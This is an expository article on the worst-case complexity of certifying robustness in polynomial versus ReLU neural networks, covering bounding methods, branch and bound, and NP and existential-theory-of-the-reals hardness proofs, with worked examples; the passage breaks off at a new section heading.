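# Verifying polynomial networks and ReLU networks: which are easier to certify?

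## What is being verified, and how do the two kinds of network differ?

A neural network is a function from numbers to numbers. Its layers combine their inputs using learned weights and then apply a nonlinear operation. An image classifier, for instance, takes the brightness of each pixel and returns a score for each class, and its answer is the class with the highest score. Verification, or certification, means proving that a network's output satisfies a stated condition for every input in a given set. The set usually contains infinitely many inputs, which can't be checked one at a time, so the proof has to use the network's structure. That structure depends heavily on the nonlinearity. A ReLU network is linear on each of finitely many regions of its input space, while a polynomial network is a single polynomial over the whole space.

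Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, define the general problem as checking that if the input lies in a set $\mathcal{X}$, then the output lies in a set $\mathcal{Y}$. Many conditions have this form or a slight extension of it. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, lists the conditions that a loan decision ignores sensitive features such as gender, and that two networks agree on every input in a region, which would let an engineer replace a large network with a small one. Most work relevant to polynomial networks concerns robustness, the condition that a small change to an image does not change its class.

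### Robustness as a minimum

Take an image $z_0$ with correct class $t$, and a perturbation radius $\epsilon$, the largest change that the robustness claim allows. Abad Rocamora, Sahin and colleagues (2022), in *Sound and Complete Verification of Polynomial Networks*, use as their input set every image in which no pixel differs from the original by more than $\epsilon$ and every pixel stays between 0 and 1. Geometrically this is a box. For each rival class $\gamma$ they define the margin

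$$g(z) = f(z)_t - f(z)_\gamma,$$

the score of the correct class minus the score of the rival, and look for its minimum over the box. If the minimum is positive for every rival, the network is robust at $z_0$. With ten classes that makes nine minimisation problems per image.

*Robustness Verification of Polynomial Neural Networks* (Alexandr, Duan and Montúfar, 2026) instead measures the change by Euclidean distance, so its input set is a ball. It describes the same condition in terms of the decision boundary, the set of points where two classes tie for the top score. The network is robust if the nearest such point is farther than $\epsilon$ from the original input. The two descriptions agree because a continuous margin cannot turn negative without passing through zero. The radii are not interchangeable between norms, though, since a change of 0.1 in every pixel of a 784-pixel image is a Euclidean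 change of 2.8.

The margin is generally not convex for either kind of network, so when a descent method reaches a local minimum, there is no way to tell from that point whether the margin is lower elsewhere in the set.

### What counts as a proof

A verifier can report that a property holds, that some input violates it, or that the result is inconclusive. It is sound if the property is true whenever it reports that the property holds. It is complete if, given enough time, it settles every question, if necessary to within a stated tolerance. Definitions in the literature differ slightly. A method that finds the exact minimum margin is both sound and complete. A method that finds only a guaranteed lower bound on the minimum is sound, because a positive bound proves robustness, but incomplete, because the network may or may not be robust when the bound is negative.

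*Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) gives a very small example. The network is $f(x) = x$, the inputs lie within 0.1 of 1, and the claim is that the output is at least 1. The input 0.99 is a counterexample. A complete verifier must return a counterexample in this case, but an incomplete one may be unable to determine whether the claim is true.

Soundness in this sense concerns a function on the real numbers, but a computer runs a slightly different function because it rounds. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) presents a network that flips its classes in one hostile deployment environment, although the theoretical network does not. A proof about the mathematical function therefore does not necessarily hold for the deployed program.

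Testing or attacking a network can disprove the property by finding a single failure, but finding none does not prove that the property holds, whether the search uses random sampling or a cleverer method. The standard attack, projected gradient descent, starts at the original input and repeatedly steps in the direction that lowers the margin, staying inside the allowed set. Suppose the margin is $x^4 - 2x^2 + 0.3x + 0.9$, the input is 0.5 and the perturbation radius is 2, so the allowed set runs from $-1.5$ to 2.5. Small steps downhill lead to the right and stop near 0.96, where the margin is still about 0.19, so the attack reports no failure. But the network is not robust, because the margin is $-0.4$ at $-1$, which is also in the allowed set.

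*Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows* (Kern, Manino and colleagues, 2026) studies networks that run on encrypted data, where engineers replace each activation with a polynomial that is accurate only over a fixed range. When a value overflows this range, the polynomial grows towards infinity and can ruin the output. Engineers usually choose the ranges by running sample data through the network. For one classifier of small colour photographs, ranges chosen this way had an overflow rate of 0.0% on a fresh test set. The researchers then searched slightly altered versions of the same test images, with rotations of up to 17 degrees and a little noise, and found overflows for 46.7% of the images. On a smaller network, the same search succeeded for only 0.10% of the images. The search can miss overflows, so 0.10% is a lower bound on the share of images that some allowed alteration would make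 overflow, and how much higher the true share might be is unclear.

### A network made of linear pieces

The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, is the function $\max(0, t)$: it passes positive numbers through and replaces negative ones with zero. Bollig gives a network with two inputs and three such neurons:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\, x_1 - x_2), \quad h_2 = \max(0,\, x_2), \quad h_3 = \max(0,\, -x_2),$$

with output $h_1 + h_2 - h_3$. Whatever the sign of $x_2$, the last two terms add up to $x_2$. If $x_1$ is the larger input, $h_1$ contributes $x_1 - x_2$ and the output is $x_1$. Otherwise $h_1$ is zero and the output is $x_2$. The network computes the maximum of its inputs.

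Each neuron is either on or off, so three neurons have at most eight on/off patterns. Here only four of these patterns fill a region of the plane, because $h_2$ and $h_3$ are never on together and are both off only where $x_2$ is exactly zero. The network is linear on each of the four regions, and only two formulas occur, $x_1$ and $x_2$. With $k$ neurons there are at most $2^k$ patterns. A complete verification method exists because this number is finite, but the number can be enormous, and robustness verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete.

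Bollig also presents a network with the same layout as this one but less tidy weights. Its outputs are close to the maximum on three test inputs: 3.049 on (3, 2), 9.026 on (4, 9) and 92.79 on (4, 93). But at $(-10, -10)$ none of its neurons is on, so it returns its final constant, 0.07, where the maximum is $-10$. A list of the network's linear pieces would have pointed to this error, which the three tests missed.

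### Two ways to build a polynomial

One construction keeps the familiar layers and changes the activation. Alexandr and colleagues use $t^d$ for a fixed whole number $d$, the same in every hidden layer. With $d = 2$, let two neurons take $z_1 + z_2$ and $z_1 - z_2$, and let the output be the difference of their squares:

$$(z_1 + z_2)^2 - (z_1 - z_2)^2 = 4 z_1 z_2.$$

Two squaring neurons have multiplied the inputs together. Adding 1 to the result and squaring it in another layer gives $16 z_1^2 z_2^2 + 8 z_1 z_2 + 1$, which has degree 4. Each hidden layer multiplies the degree by $d$, so ten squaring layers can reach degree 1,024.

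The other construction has no activation function. Abad Rocamora and colleagues start from a linear map of the input, $x^{(1)} = W_{[1]}^\top z$, and then repeat

$$x^{(n)} = (W_{[n]}^\top z) * x^{(n-1)} + x^{(n-1)},$$

where $*$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Every step goes back to the raw input, multiplies the current signal by a new linear combination of it, and adds the old signal back in. A last linear map turns $x^{(N)}$ into class scores.

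To see it happen with two neurons, let $x^{(1)} = (z_1 + z_2,\; z_1 - z_2)$, and let the next weight matrix pick out $(z_1, z_2)$. Then

$$x^{(2)}_1 = z_1(z_1 + z_2) + (z_1 + z_2) = z_1^2 + z_1 z_2 + z_1 + z_2,$$

$$x^{(2)}_2 = z_2(z_1 - z_2) + (z_1 - z_2) = z_1 z_2 - z_2^2 + z_1 - z_2.$$

If the output is the first neuron minus the second, the network computes $z_1^2 + z_2^2 + 2 z_2$. Another step would multiply each neuron by one more linear expression and bring the degree to 3. Each step adds one to the degree, so ten steps in total give degree 10, while ten squaring layers give degree 1,024.

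In this version of the recursion, each neuron's new value is its own previous value multiplied by $w^\top z + 1$, so after $N$ steps the neuron is a product of $N$ linear expressions (with constants). *Regularization of polynomial networks for image recognition* (2023) gives a more general recursion, in which a matrix mixes the neurons between steps. The degree still rises by one at each step, but the neurons no longer split into such factors.

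A polynomial network has a formula, but nobody writes it out. *Hadamard product in deep learning* (2025), a survey of networks that multiply signals element by element, includes sample code whose default settings are degree 4, 16 neurons per step and images of 28 by 28 pixels. A network of that size has about 50,000 weights, while a general polynomial of degree 4 in 784 variables, one per pixel, has about 16 billion coefficients. The network is a compressed description of a very long expression, and a verifier that tries to expand it will run out of memory before it can check anything.

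### Why anyone builds them

Image recognition was an early motive for polynomial networks. *Deep Polynomial Neural Networks* (2020) introduced Π-Nets, a family of product-based designs, and reported good results on images, graphs and audio without activation functions. Its state-of-the-art results, in image generation, face verification and 3D shape modelling, came from versions that add ordinary activation functions. These hybrids are no longer polynomials, so a method that verifies polynomials does not cover them.

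Encryption is a more practical reason to use polynomials. Kern and colleagues work with CKKS, a scheme that lets a server compute on encrypted data without decrypting it. CKKS supports only addition, multiplication and rotation of arrays. A ReLU needs a comparison with zero, so a polynomial has to replace it. Some designers fit that polynomial to an existing activation, while *AutoPoly-HE* (2026) trains the polynomial's coefficients together with the network's weights.

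Polynomial networks also appeal to people who want to know what a network has learned. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, examined layers of the form $(Wx) * (Vx)$. Each output is a quadratic form $x^\top B x$ whose matrix $B$ comes directly from the weights, so standard linear algebra can break it into a sum of squares, each with its own coefficient. In a digit classifier with one such layer, only a small fraction of the coefficients were large enough to matter, and the researchers could construct adversarial images from the weights alone. This is evidence that an explicit formula can be useful, but it comes from a shallow network of degree 2, and finding a failure is easier than proving that none exists.

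### Bounds, and why they come out loose

The exact minimum is usually too hard to compute, so verifiers work with bounds. The simplest method is interval bound propagation, which passes a lower and an upper bound for each quantity through the network, one operation at a time. For a weighted sum, the lower bound uses the lower bound of each input with a positive weight and the upper bound of each input with a negative weight. For a ReLU, the method applies the function to both bounds. For a product of two intervals, it computes the four products of their endpoints and keeps the smallest and the largest. These rules suffice for both kinds of network, and one pass gives a valid lower bound on the margin.

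Interval arithmetic gives valid but often loose bounds, because it does not track when two quantities depend on the same input. *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022) illustrates this with $x - x$ for $x$ between 0 and 1. The answer is 0, but interval subtraction gives $[-1, 1]$ because it treats the two occurrences of $x$ as different variables. Squares have the same problem. If $t$ lies in $[-1, 2]$, then $t^2$ lies in $[0, 4]$, but the product rule applied to $t \cdot t$ gives $[-2, 4]$.

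ReLU networks have the same problem. In the maximum network, if both inputs range over $[0, 1]$, then $h_1$ and $h_2$ lie in $[0, 1]$ and $h_3$ is 0, so interval propagation puts the output in $[0, 2]$. The true range is $[0, 1]$. The bound is loose because $x_2$ enters once with a minus sign and once with a plus, and interval propagation does not account for the cancellation. *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026) describes how this over-approximation grows as weak bounds pass from layer to layer.

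A relaxation is an easier problem whose optimum is a guaranteed bound on the optimum of the original, and interval propagation is about the crudest kind. Finer relaxations keep some of the dependence between values. Symbolic intervals, for example, carry linear expressions in the inputs through the network instead of numbers. In a small example in *Accelerating Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks Guided by Target Labels* (2020), plain intervals give an output range of $[-5, 7]$ and symbolic ones give $[-1, 3]$. For smooth functions, alpha-convexification adds a quadratic term that makes the margin convex and keeps it below the original. A bound on the network's Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of output change to input change, also limits how far the margin can fall. Tighter bounds generally take longer to compute.

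### Splitting the problem

When a bound is too loose to decide, the usual remedy is branch and bound. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024) describes the general scheme. The verifier starts with the whole input set and bounds the margin on it. If the lower bound is high enough, the set is proved and can be discarded. If the upper bound is negative, every point in the set is a counterexample and the search stops. Otherwise the verifier splits the set, adds the parts to a list of sets to check, and repeats the process on each. The property is proved once the list is empty. Smaller parts have tighter bounds, which is how an incomplete bounding method becomes part of a complete verifier. A tolerance is sometimes necessary because the minimum may be exactly zero, in which case the lower bounds can keep approaching zero without ever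 reaching it.

Suppose the margin is $x^2 - x + 0.3$ on $[0, 1]$. Its true minimum is 0.05, at $x = 0.5$, so the property holds. Interval propagation gives a lower bound of $-0.7$. Halving the interval gives bounds of $-0.2$ and $-0.45$, which are still too low to prove the property. Bisecting wherever the bound fails eventually proves it with fifteen pieces, the narrowest of width 1/32. The same polynomial can be written as $(x - 0.5)^2 + 0.05$, where $x$ occurs only once. In that form, one interval evaluation with the proper rule for squares proves the property without splitting.

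To prove that the ReLU network for the maximum outputs less than 1.5 when both inputs lie in $[0, 1]$, we need a tighter upper bound than the 2 that interval propagation gave. The neuron $h_1$ is unstable, meaning that its input can be positive or negative within the input set, so we can split the proof into two cases by that sign. The output is exactly $x_1$ in one case and exactly $x_2$ in the other, and neither exceeds 1, so one split completes the proof. This split removed the nonlinearity altogether, whereas splitting the interval for $x$ only tightened the polynomial's bounds.

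Both examples are easier to verify than most networks of their kind. A ReLU network with $k$ unstable neurons may need up to $2^k$ cases. Completing the square is easy in one variable, but no comparable method works for a quartic in 784 variables. Bisection alone does not scale either, because halving the range of every pixel once produces $2^{784}$ boxes. Verifiers therefore depend on settling most of the problem with far fewer splits.

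A verifier for a ReLU network has to solve a finite list of easy problems. The margin is linear on each piece, so a linear program finds its minimum quickly, but there may be far too many pieces to check. A verifier for a polynomial network has a single problem with no cases to enumerate. It can differentiate and rewrite the expression, but the expression is non-convex and enormous when written out. It is not obvious which problem is easier. Existing tools do not give a clean comparison, because most verification methods assume ReLU networks, and Kern and colleagues point out that many of the strongest do not readily apply to polynomials of high degree. If polynomial networks turn out harder to certify today, the reason may be partly the mathematics and partly the years of engineering that went into ReLU verification.

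## How hard is verification in the worst case?

In the worst case, polynomial networks are probably harder to verify than ReLU networks. Complexity theory measures this difficulty by how fast the running time has to grow with the size of the problem instance, counting only the hardest instances of each size. The difference between the two kinds of network depends on how exact the answer has to be, and in one special case polynomial networks are easier.

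Theorists usually study the reachability problem. An instance has a network with rational weights, a list of linear inequalities on its inputs and another list on its outputs. The question is whether any input satisfying the first list produces an output satisfying the second. For robustness, the first list describes the box around an image, and the second requires the rival class to score at least as high as the correct one. The network is robust if the answer is no for every rival.

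A problem is in NP if every yes answer has a short certificate, extra information that lets a computer confirm the answer in polynomial time (time bounded by a fixed power of the instance's size). A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for an NP-complete problem, and most researchers believe none exists.

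### An on/off pattern as a certificate

The obvious certificate for reachability is the input itself, since a computer can run the network on it and check the inequalities. Katz and colleagues used this argument in *Reluplex* (2017), where they claimed that reachability is NP-complete. In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022), Sälzer and Lange pointed out a gap: inputs have real-valued coordinates, and Katz and colleagues gave no limit on how many digits a suitable input might need. If even the shortest suitable input were exponentially long, a computer could not read it in polynomial time.

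The repair uses a different certificate, which lists whether each neuron is on or off. Suppose a neuron receives the weighted sum $s$ and outputs $y$. If the certificate marks the neuron as on, we require $s \ge 0$ and $y = s$; if off, we require $s \le 0$ and $y = 0$. These conditions are linear, so together with the two lists of inequalities they form a linear program, which is solvable in polynomial time. Any suitable input produces some on/off pattern, and the linear program for that pattern has a solution. Conversely, any solution of such a program contains a suitable input.

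Checking whether the maximum network from the previous section can output at least 1.5 with both inputs in $[0, 1]$ gives eight such programs, one per pattern, and none of them has a solution.

This argument also closes the original gap. If a linear program with rational coefficients has a solution, it has one of polynomial length, so a short suitable input exists whenever any suitable input does. The same reasoning applies to every piecewise linear activation if the certificate specifies the active piece of each neuron. Since only the activation pattern must be guessed, reachability takes polynomial time for networks with a fixed number of ReLU neurons, however many inputs they have. Complete ReLU verifiers rely on this when they branch on the phases of individual neurons.

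### A logical formula as a network

To show that reachability is NP-hard, it is enough to translate a problem that is already known to be NP-hard into it. The usual choice is 3SAT. An instance is a formula made of clauses, such as

$$(X_0 \lor X_1 \lor X_2) \land (\lnot X_0 \lor X_1 \lor \lnot X_2) \land (\lnot X_1 \lor X_2 \lor X_3),$$

and the question is whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes at least one entry in every clause true. The translation gives the network one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and assembles the formula from small pieces called gadgets:

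$$\mathrm{not}(x) = 1 - x, \qquad \mathrm{or}(x_1, x_2, x_3) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x_1 - x_2 - x_3).$$

If all three inputs of the or-gadget are 0, the ReLU outputs 1 and the gadget outputs 0. If at least one input is 1, the ReLU receives zero or a negative number and outputs 0, so the gadget outputs 1. The and-gadget adds the clause outputs, and the output condition requires the sum to equal the number of clauses. In the example, making $X_0$ true and the rest false gives a sum of 3, so the formula is satisfiable. Making $X_2$ true as well gives a sum of 2, because every entry of the second clause is then false.

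So far this works only if the inputs are exactly 0 or 1. Linear inequalities cannot enforce that, because any set they define that contains 0 and 1 also contains everything in between. If every input is ½, every negated input is also ½, so each or-gadget receives a total of 1.5 and every clause outputs 1. Every formula would then appear satisfiable.

Katz and colleagues added a further gadget to exclude such inputs:

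$$\mathrm{bool}_\varepsilon(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(\varepsilon - x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x + \varepsilon - 1),$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small constant. They claimed that for $x$ between 0 and 1, the output lies between 0 and $\varepsilon$ only if $x$ is within $\varepsilon$ of 0 or 1. Sälzer and Lange showed that this is false. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $x = 0.5$, both terms are zero, so the gadget accepts the very input it was supposed to exclude. In fact it accepts every $x$ between 0 and 1. Their replacement is

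$$\mathrm{bool}(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(\tfrac12 - x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x - \tfrac12) - \tfrac12 = |x - \tfrac12| - \tfrac12,$$

which is zero exactly when $x$ is 0 or 1. If the output conditions require each of these gadgets to output zero and the clause sum to equal the number of clauses, then a suitable input exists exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

Some gadgets pass a number through without applying a ReLU, but this does not weaken the result, because two ReLU neurons can pass the same number through using $t = \mathrm{ReLU}(t) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-t)$. Sälzer and Lange (2021) report in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* that Katz and colleagues repaired the faulty gadget differently in an extended version of their paper, but left the gap about the length of the input. Sälzer and Lange doubted only the proofs of the theorem, not the theorem itself.

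### How small can a hard network be?

The construction above uses several layers and many outputs. Sälzer and Lange also give a version with one hidden layer and one output. For a formula with $n$ variables, the network computes

$$F(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left|x_i - \tfrac12\right| \;-\; \sum_{\text{clauses}} \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - \ell_1 - \ell_2 - \ell_3),$$

where each $\ell$ is $x_i$ or $1 - x_i$, depending on whether the clause contains the variable or its negation. On the box $[0,1]^n$, each absolute value is at most ½ and each clause can only subtract, so $F$ never exceeds $n/2$. It reaches $n/2$ only if every input is 0 or 1 and every clause is true.

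The problem remains hard if the verifier is allowed a small tolerance instead of having to test for exactly $n/2$. Suppose the formula is unsatisfiable and each clause has three different variables. Round each coordinate of any input to the nearer of 0 and 1, and let $\delta_i$ be the distance that coordinate $i$ moves. The absolute values in $F$ add up to $n/2$ minus the sum of all the $\delta_i$. Some clause is false at the rounded point, and at the original input it subtracts at least 1 minus the sum of its own three $\delta_i$ from $F$. So $F$ is at most $n/2 - 1$ everywhere. A verifier that determines the maximum of $F$ to within 0.4 can therefore still solve 3SAT. More generally, Isac and Zohar (2023), in *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, report that approximate reachability is NP-complete.

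This is also a robustness problem in the usual sense. The box $[0,1]^n$ is the set of images whose pixels each differ from a uniform grey image by at most ½. Suppose the rival class's score is $F(x)$ and the correct class's score is always $n/2 - ½$. Then the classifier is robust at the grey image exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable.

A radius of ½ is enormous, and one might hope that small radii are easier. Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024), in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, rule this out in the worst case. They start from a problem about graphs: given a graph whose edges have positive or negative whole-number weights, is there a way to divide the vertices into two groups so that the edges between the groups have a positive total weight? This problem, Positive Cut, is NP-complete. Their network has one input per vertex, one hidden layer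 and the output

$$\phi(x) = \sum_{\text{edges } ij} w_{ij}\,|x_i - x_j|,$$

and the question is whether $\phi$ is positive anywhere. If we set $x_i = 1$ for one group and $x_i = 0$ for the other, $\phi$ is the weight of the cut. So a positive cut gives a positive output.

The converse also holds, because every value of $\phi$ is a combination of cut weights with non-negative coefficients, so if the value is positive, at least one of those cuts must have positive weight. For example, a triangle with weights $w_{12} = 2$, $w_{13} = -1$ and $w_{23} = -3$ and the input $(5, 3, 0)$ gives the output $2 \cdot 2 - 1 \cdot 5 - 3 \cdot 3 = -10$. As a threshold moves down from 5 to 0, it separates vertex 1 from the other two between 5 and 3, a cut of weight 1, and separates vertex 3 from the other two between 3 and 0, a cut of weight $-4$. Weighting each cut by the distance the threshold travels gives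 $2 \cdot 1 + 3 \cdot (-4) = -10$ again.

This network has no constant terms, so halving the input halves the output. If $\phi$ is positive anywhere, it is therefore positive arbitrarily close to the origin, and we can shift the origin to any image. This makes the problem equally hard for a box or a ball of any positive radius. Froese and colleagues say that hardness for one hidden layer and one output was an open question before their work. Sälzer and Lange's construction seems to have already settled it for the unit box, so the new result is probably that hardness doesn't depend on the shape or size of the input set.

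Both constructions need many inputs. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, show that depth can replace them, since verification is NP-complete even for ReLU networks with four inputs and at most four neurons in each layer. Their network simulates a computer program step by step through its layers. It stores a string of bits as a single number by writing 0 as the base-4 digit 1 and 1 as the digit 3, so the string 10 becomes $3/4 + 1/16 = 0.8125$. Most numbers in a box do not encode a string, and no continuous function can map the whole box to valid codes without sending every point to the same value. The network therefore uses its fourth coordinate to flag an input as soon as the simulation reads an invalid digit, so that invalid inputs are not accepted as solutions. If the same block of layers can repeat without limit, it is undecidable whether the network ever reaches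 a given region.

Restricting the weights does not make verification much easier either. Sälzer and Lange prove that it is still NP-hard for networks whose weights and constants take only three values: zero, one positive number and one negative number.

### Finding a failure and ruling one out

Reachability means deciding whether a failure exists, while certification means deciding whether every input is safe. A yes answer to one is a no answer to the other, so an algorithm for either solves both in the same time. They differ in which answers have short certificates. Robustness of ReLU networks is in coNP, the class of problems whose no answers have short certificates, because a single counterexample refutes it. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) lists both interval verification and network equivalence as coNP-complete, which puts them among the hardest problems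 in this class. It places some problems about hidden triggers in a higher complexity class, because they involve deciding whether there is one trigger that works for all inputs.

If every robust ReLU network had a short certificate of robustness, NP would equal coNP, which most researchers doubt. So even a verifier that split each problem in the best possible way might have to produce an exponentially long proof.

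*Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2024) proves that robustness is in coNP for piecewise linear activations if we measure a perturbation by its largest coordinate or the sum of its coordinates, both in absolute value. The proof does not cover Euclidean distance, because finitely many linear inequalities cannot define a Euclidean ball. It can probably be extended for classification, because once the on/off pattern is fixed, finding the closest misclassified input is a convex quadratic program with linear constraints, which can be solved in polynomial time.

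### Why the argument fails for polynomials

A squaring neuron has no on and off states, so we cannot guess a pattern of states that makes the remaining problem linear. We could guess the input instead, but a suitable input may have no finite decimal expansion. Sälzer and Lange closed this gap for ReLU networks, but it remains for polynomial networks. For example, if a network computes $x^2$ and the output has to equal 2, the only suitable inputs are $\sqrt2$ and $-\sqrt2$. We can describe $\sqrt2$ indirectly as the positive root of $x^2 - 2$, but nobody knows how to keep such descriptions short for systems with many variables.

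Checking a counterexample can be hard even when the input is a simple number. With input 2, one squaring layer outputs 4, two output 16, and $k$ layers output $2^{2^k}$, a number with about $2^k$ bits. Forty layers with one neuron each produce a number that takes about 137 gigabytes to write down. Restricting inputs to pixel values between 0 and 1 doesn't help, because repeatedly squaring ½ gives a fraction whose denominator is just as long. The check requires only the sign of the margin, not all its digits, but finding the sign is also difficult. *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (Schaefer, Cardinal and Miltzow, 2024) discusses the problem of deciding whether a sequence of additions, subtractions and multiplications ends in a positive number. The best known upper bound on this problem's complexity is far above NP.

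The product-based networks of Abad Rocamora and colleagues do not have this second problem. Each step raises the degree by only one, so the length of the numbers grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps.

### The existential theory of the reals

Since NP does not seem to fit, theorists use a larger class. The existential theory of the reals is the set of true statements of the form "there exist real numbers $x_1, \dots, x_n$ such that...", followed by polynomial equations and inequalities with integer coefficients, possibly combined with "and", "or" and "not". For example, it contains the statement "there exist real numbers $x$ and $y$ such that $x < y$ and $x^2 = 2$". The class $\exists\mathbb{R}$ contains every problem that a computer can translate into such a statement in polynomial time. A problem is $\exists\mathbb{R}$-complete if it is in this class and is at least as hard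 as every other problem in it.

NP lies inside $\exists\mathbb{R}$ because polynomial equations can force variables to be 0 or 1 and so express 3SAT. $\exists\mathbb{R}$ lies inside PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, though possibly in exponential time. As Schaefer and colleagues explain, nobody has proved that NP and $\exists\mathbb{R}$ are different, but most researchers think they probably are.

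*Complexity of Reachability Problems in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2023) classifies the complexity of reachability problems by activation function. The table adds the linear case, which can be solved in polynomial time according to Wurm's 2024 paper.

| Activation | Exact reachability |
|---|---|
| Linear | Polynomial time |
| Piecewise linear with rational coefficients, but not linear (such as ReLU) | NP-complete |
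| Any non-linear polynomial | $\exists\mathbb{R}$-complete |
| The exponential function and various sigmoidal functions | $\exists\mathbb{R}$-hard |

Polynomial networks belong to their complexity class because they can be translated into a statement about real numbers, with one variable per neuron and one equation per activation. The statement avoids the huge numbers that repeated squaring can produce, because it contains equations such as $y_2 = y_1^2$ and $y_3 = y_2^2$ rather than the values of $y_2$ and $y_3$.

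In the other direction, additions and multiplications are enough to build any system of polynomial equations. A network's weighted sums perform the additions, and squaring neurons provide the multiplications through

$$xy = \tfrac12\left((x+y)^2 - x^2 - y^2\right).$$

Cubes work too, because $(t+1)^3 - t^3 = 3t^2 + 3t + 1$, so the difference of two cubing neurons is a quadratic. For higher powers we can take differences repeatedly, since each one lowers the degree by one. A higher degree therefore does not put reachability in a harder complexity class than squaring does.

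Networks with smooth activations that are not polynomials may be harder to verify. Polynomial networks have a verification algorithm that always terminates. Isac and Zohar show that whether any algorithm can verify networks with sigmoid or tanh activations is equivalent to an open problem of Tarski's.

### How much of the difference survives a tolerance?

The extra hardness of polynomials comes with extremely small numbers. Consider the following polynomial on the box $[0,1]^{10}$:

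$$p(x) = (2x_1 - 1)^2 + \sum_{i=1}^{9} \left(x_{i+1} - x_i^2\right)^2 + x_{10}^2.$$

The polynomial $p$ is zero only if every square is zero, which requires $x_1 = ½$, each later coordinate to be the square of the one before, and $x_{10} = 0$. Repeatedly squaring ½ never gives 0, so $p$ is positive on the whole box. But at the point that meets every condition except the last, $x_{10} = 2^{-512}$ and $p = 2^{-1024}$, which is less than $10^{-308}$, even though $p$ has degree 4 and only ten variables. If $p$ were a network's margin, the network would be robust, but no verifier that works to a practical tolerance could distinguish it from a network whose margin reaches zero.

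Suppose a verifier only has to tell a margin of at least $\delta$ everywhere from a margin that is zero or negative somewhere. On a bounded box, a network with a fixed number of squaring layers has a Lipschitz constant at most exponential in the network's size. We can therefore round any counterexample to polynomially many digits while changing the margin by less than $\delta/2$. The rounded input is a short certificate that we can check in polynomial time, because the numbers in the computation stay short enough. With this tolerance, finding a counterexample is back in NP, as it is for ReLU networks. The same argument applies to the product-based networks with any number of steps.

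It does not apply to squaring networks of unlimited depth, whose Lipschitz constants can be doubly exponential. Bournez and colleagues prove that verification with a tolerance is NP-complete for networks with six neurons per layer for several other smooth activations, including tanh and sigmoid, but their theorem explicitly excludes polynomials.

### One case where the polynomial is easier

Take a network with one hidden layer of squaring neurons. Its margin is a quadratic,

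$$g(z) = z^\top B z + b^\top z + c,$$

where $B$ is a symmetric matrix. It need not be convex, but we can still find its minimum over a Euclidean ball in polynomial time. Place the centre of the ball at the origin and rotate the coordinates so that they line up with the eigenvectors of $B$. The ball does not change, and the margin becomes a sum of separate one-variable quadratics, $\lambda_i u_i^2 + \beta_i u_i$, plus a constant. If the minimum lies on the surface of the ball, there is a number $\mu \ge 0$ with

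$$u_i = -\frac{\beta_i}{2(\lambda_i + \mu)}$$

for every $i$, where no $\lambda_i + \mu$ is negative. Increasing $\mu$ moves this point towards the centre, so a search over a single number finds the value at which its distance from the centre equals the perturbation radius. (If some $\lambda_i + \mu$ is zero, the formula needs a small correction.)

For a box this method fails, because rotating the coordinates tilts the box. In fact the problem becomes NP-hard, as Positive Cut shows once more. Consider the quadratic

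$$q(x) = \sum_{\text{edges } ij} w_{ij}\,(x_i + x_j - 2x_i x_j).$$

If all coordinates are 0 or 1, each bracket is 1 when the two vertices are in different groups and 0 otherwise, so $q$ is the weight of the cut. Because $q$ is linear in each variable separately, we can move the coordinates to 0 or 1 one at a time without lowering $q$. The maximum over the box is therefore at a corner, and the margin $½ - q(x)$ stays positive exactly when no cut has positive weight. The weights are whole numbers, so the minimum margin is either at least $½$ or at most $-½$, and allowing a tolerance does not make the problem easier here either.

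For networks with a single hidden layer, verification over a Euclidean ball is easy with squaring activations and coNP-hard with ReLU. Squaring networks lose this advantage when a second squaring layer is added, because the margin becomes a quartic, and minimising a quartic over a ball is NP-hard. Exact methods for such margins have to examine many critical points, which are counted by the Euclidean distance degree.

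### What this predicts for trained networks

The hardness results rule out a verifier that is complete and fast on every network, unless P equals NP. We can infer much less from them about any particular network. Sälzer and Lange argue that the conditions for hardness, such as having one positive, one negative and one zero weight, are easily met in practice, and that useful classes of easy networks are therefore unlikely to exist. The conditions are easily met, but a network can meet them without encoding a difficult formula. The hard networks in these proofs have carefully chosen weights, and there is no obvious reason gradient descent would produce them. Even for 3SAT itself, modern solvers handle many large industrial instances, although they fail on some small ones.

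For ReLU networks, the number of unstable neurons is a better guide to difficulty than the complexity class. If only 20 of 1,000 neurons are unstable on the input set, there are at most $2^{20}$ linear programs to solve, about a million, instead of $2^{1000}$. Having few inputs can also help. For a one-hidden-layer network without constant terms, such as the one in the cut construction, Froese and colleagues show that checking the output along at most $2m^{d-1}$ directions is enough, where $m$ is the number of hidden neurons and $d$ the number of inputs. With 100 neurons and three inputs, that is at most 20,000 directions. The width-4 result shows that this guarantee does not extend to deep networks with few inputs.

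A squaring neuron is not linear on any interval, so polynomial networks have no stable neurons to discount. But a square is almost linear on a small interval. If $t$ ranges over an interval of width $w$, the straight line between the endpoints of $t^2$ is at most $w^2/4$ above the curve, so halving the width cuts the error to a quarter. For a ReLU whose kink is in the middle of the interval, the error is $w/4$, and halving the width while keeping the interval centered on the kink only halves the error. Splitting the interval exactly at the kink removes the ReLU's error altogether, as it did for the maximum network.

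## How do complete verifiers exploit the linear pieces of a ReLU network?

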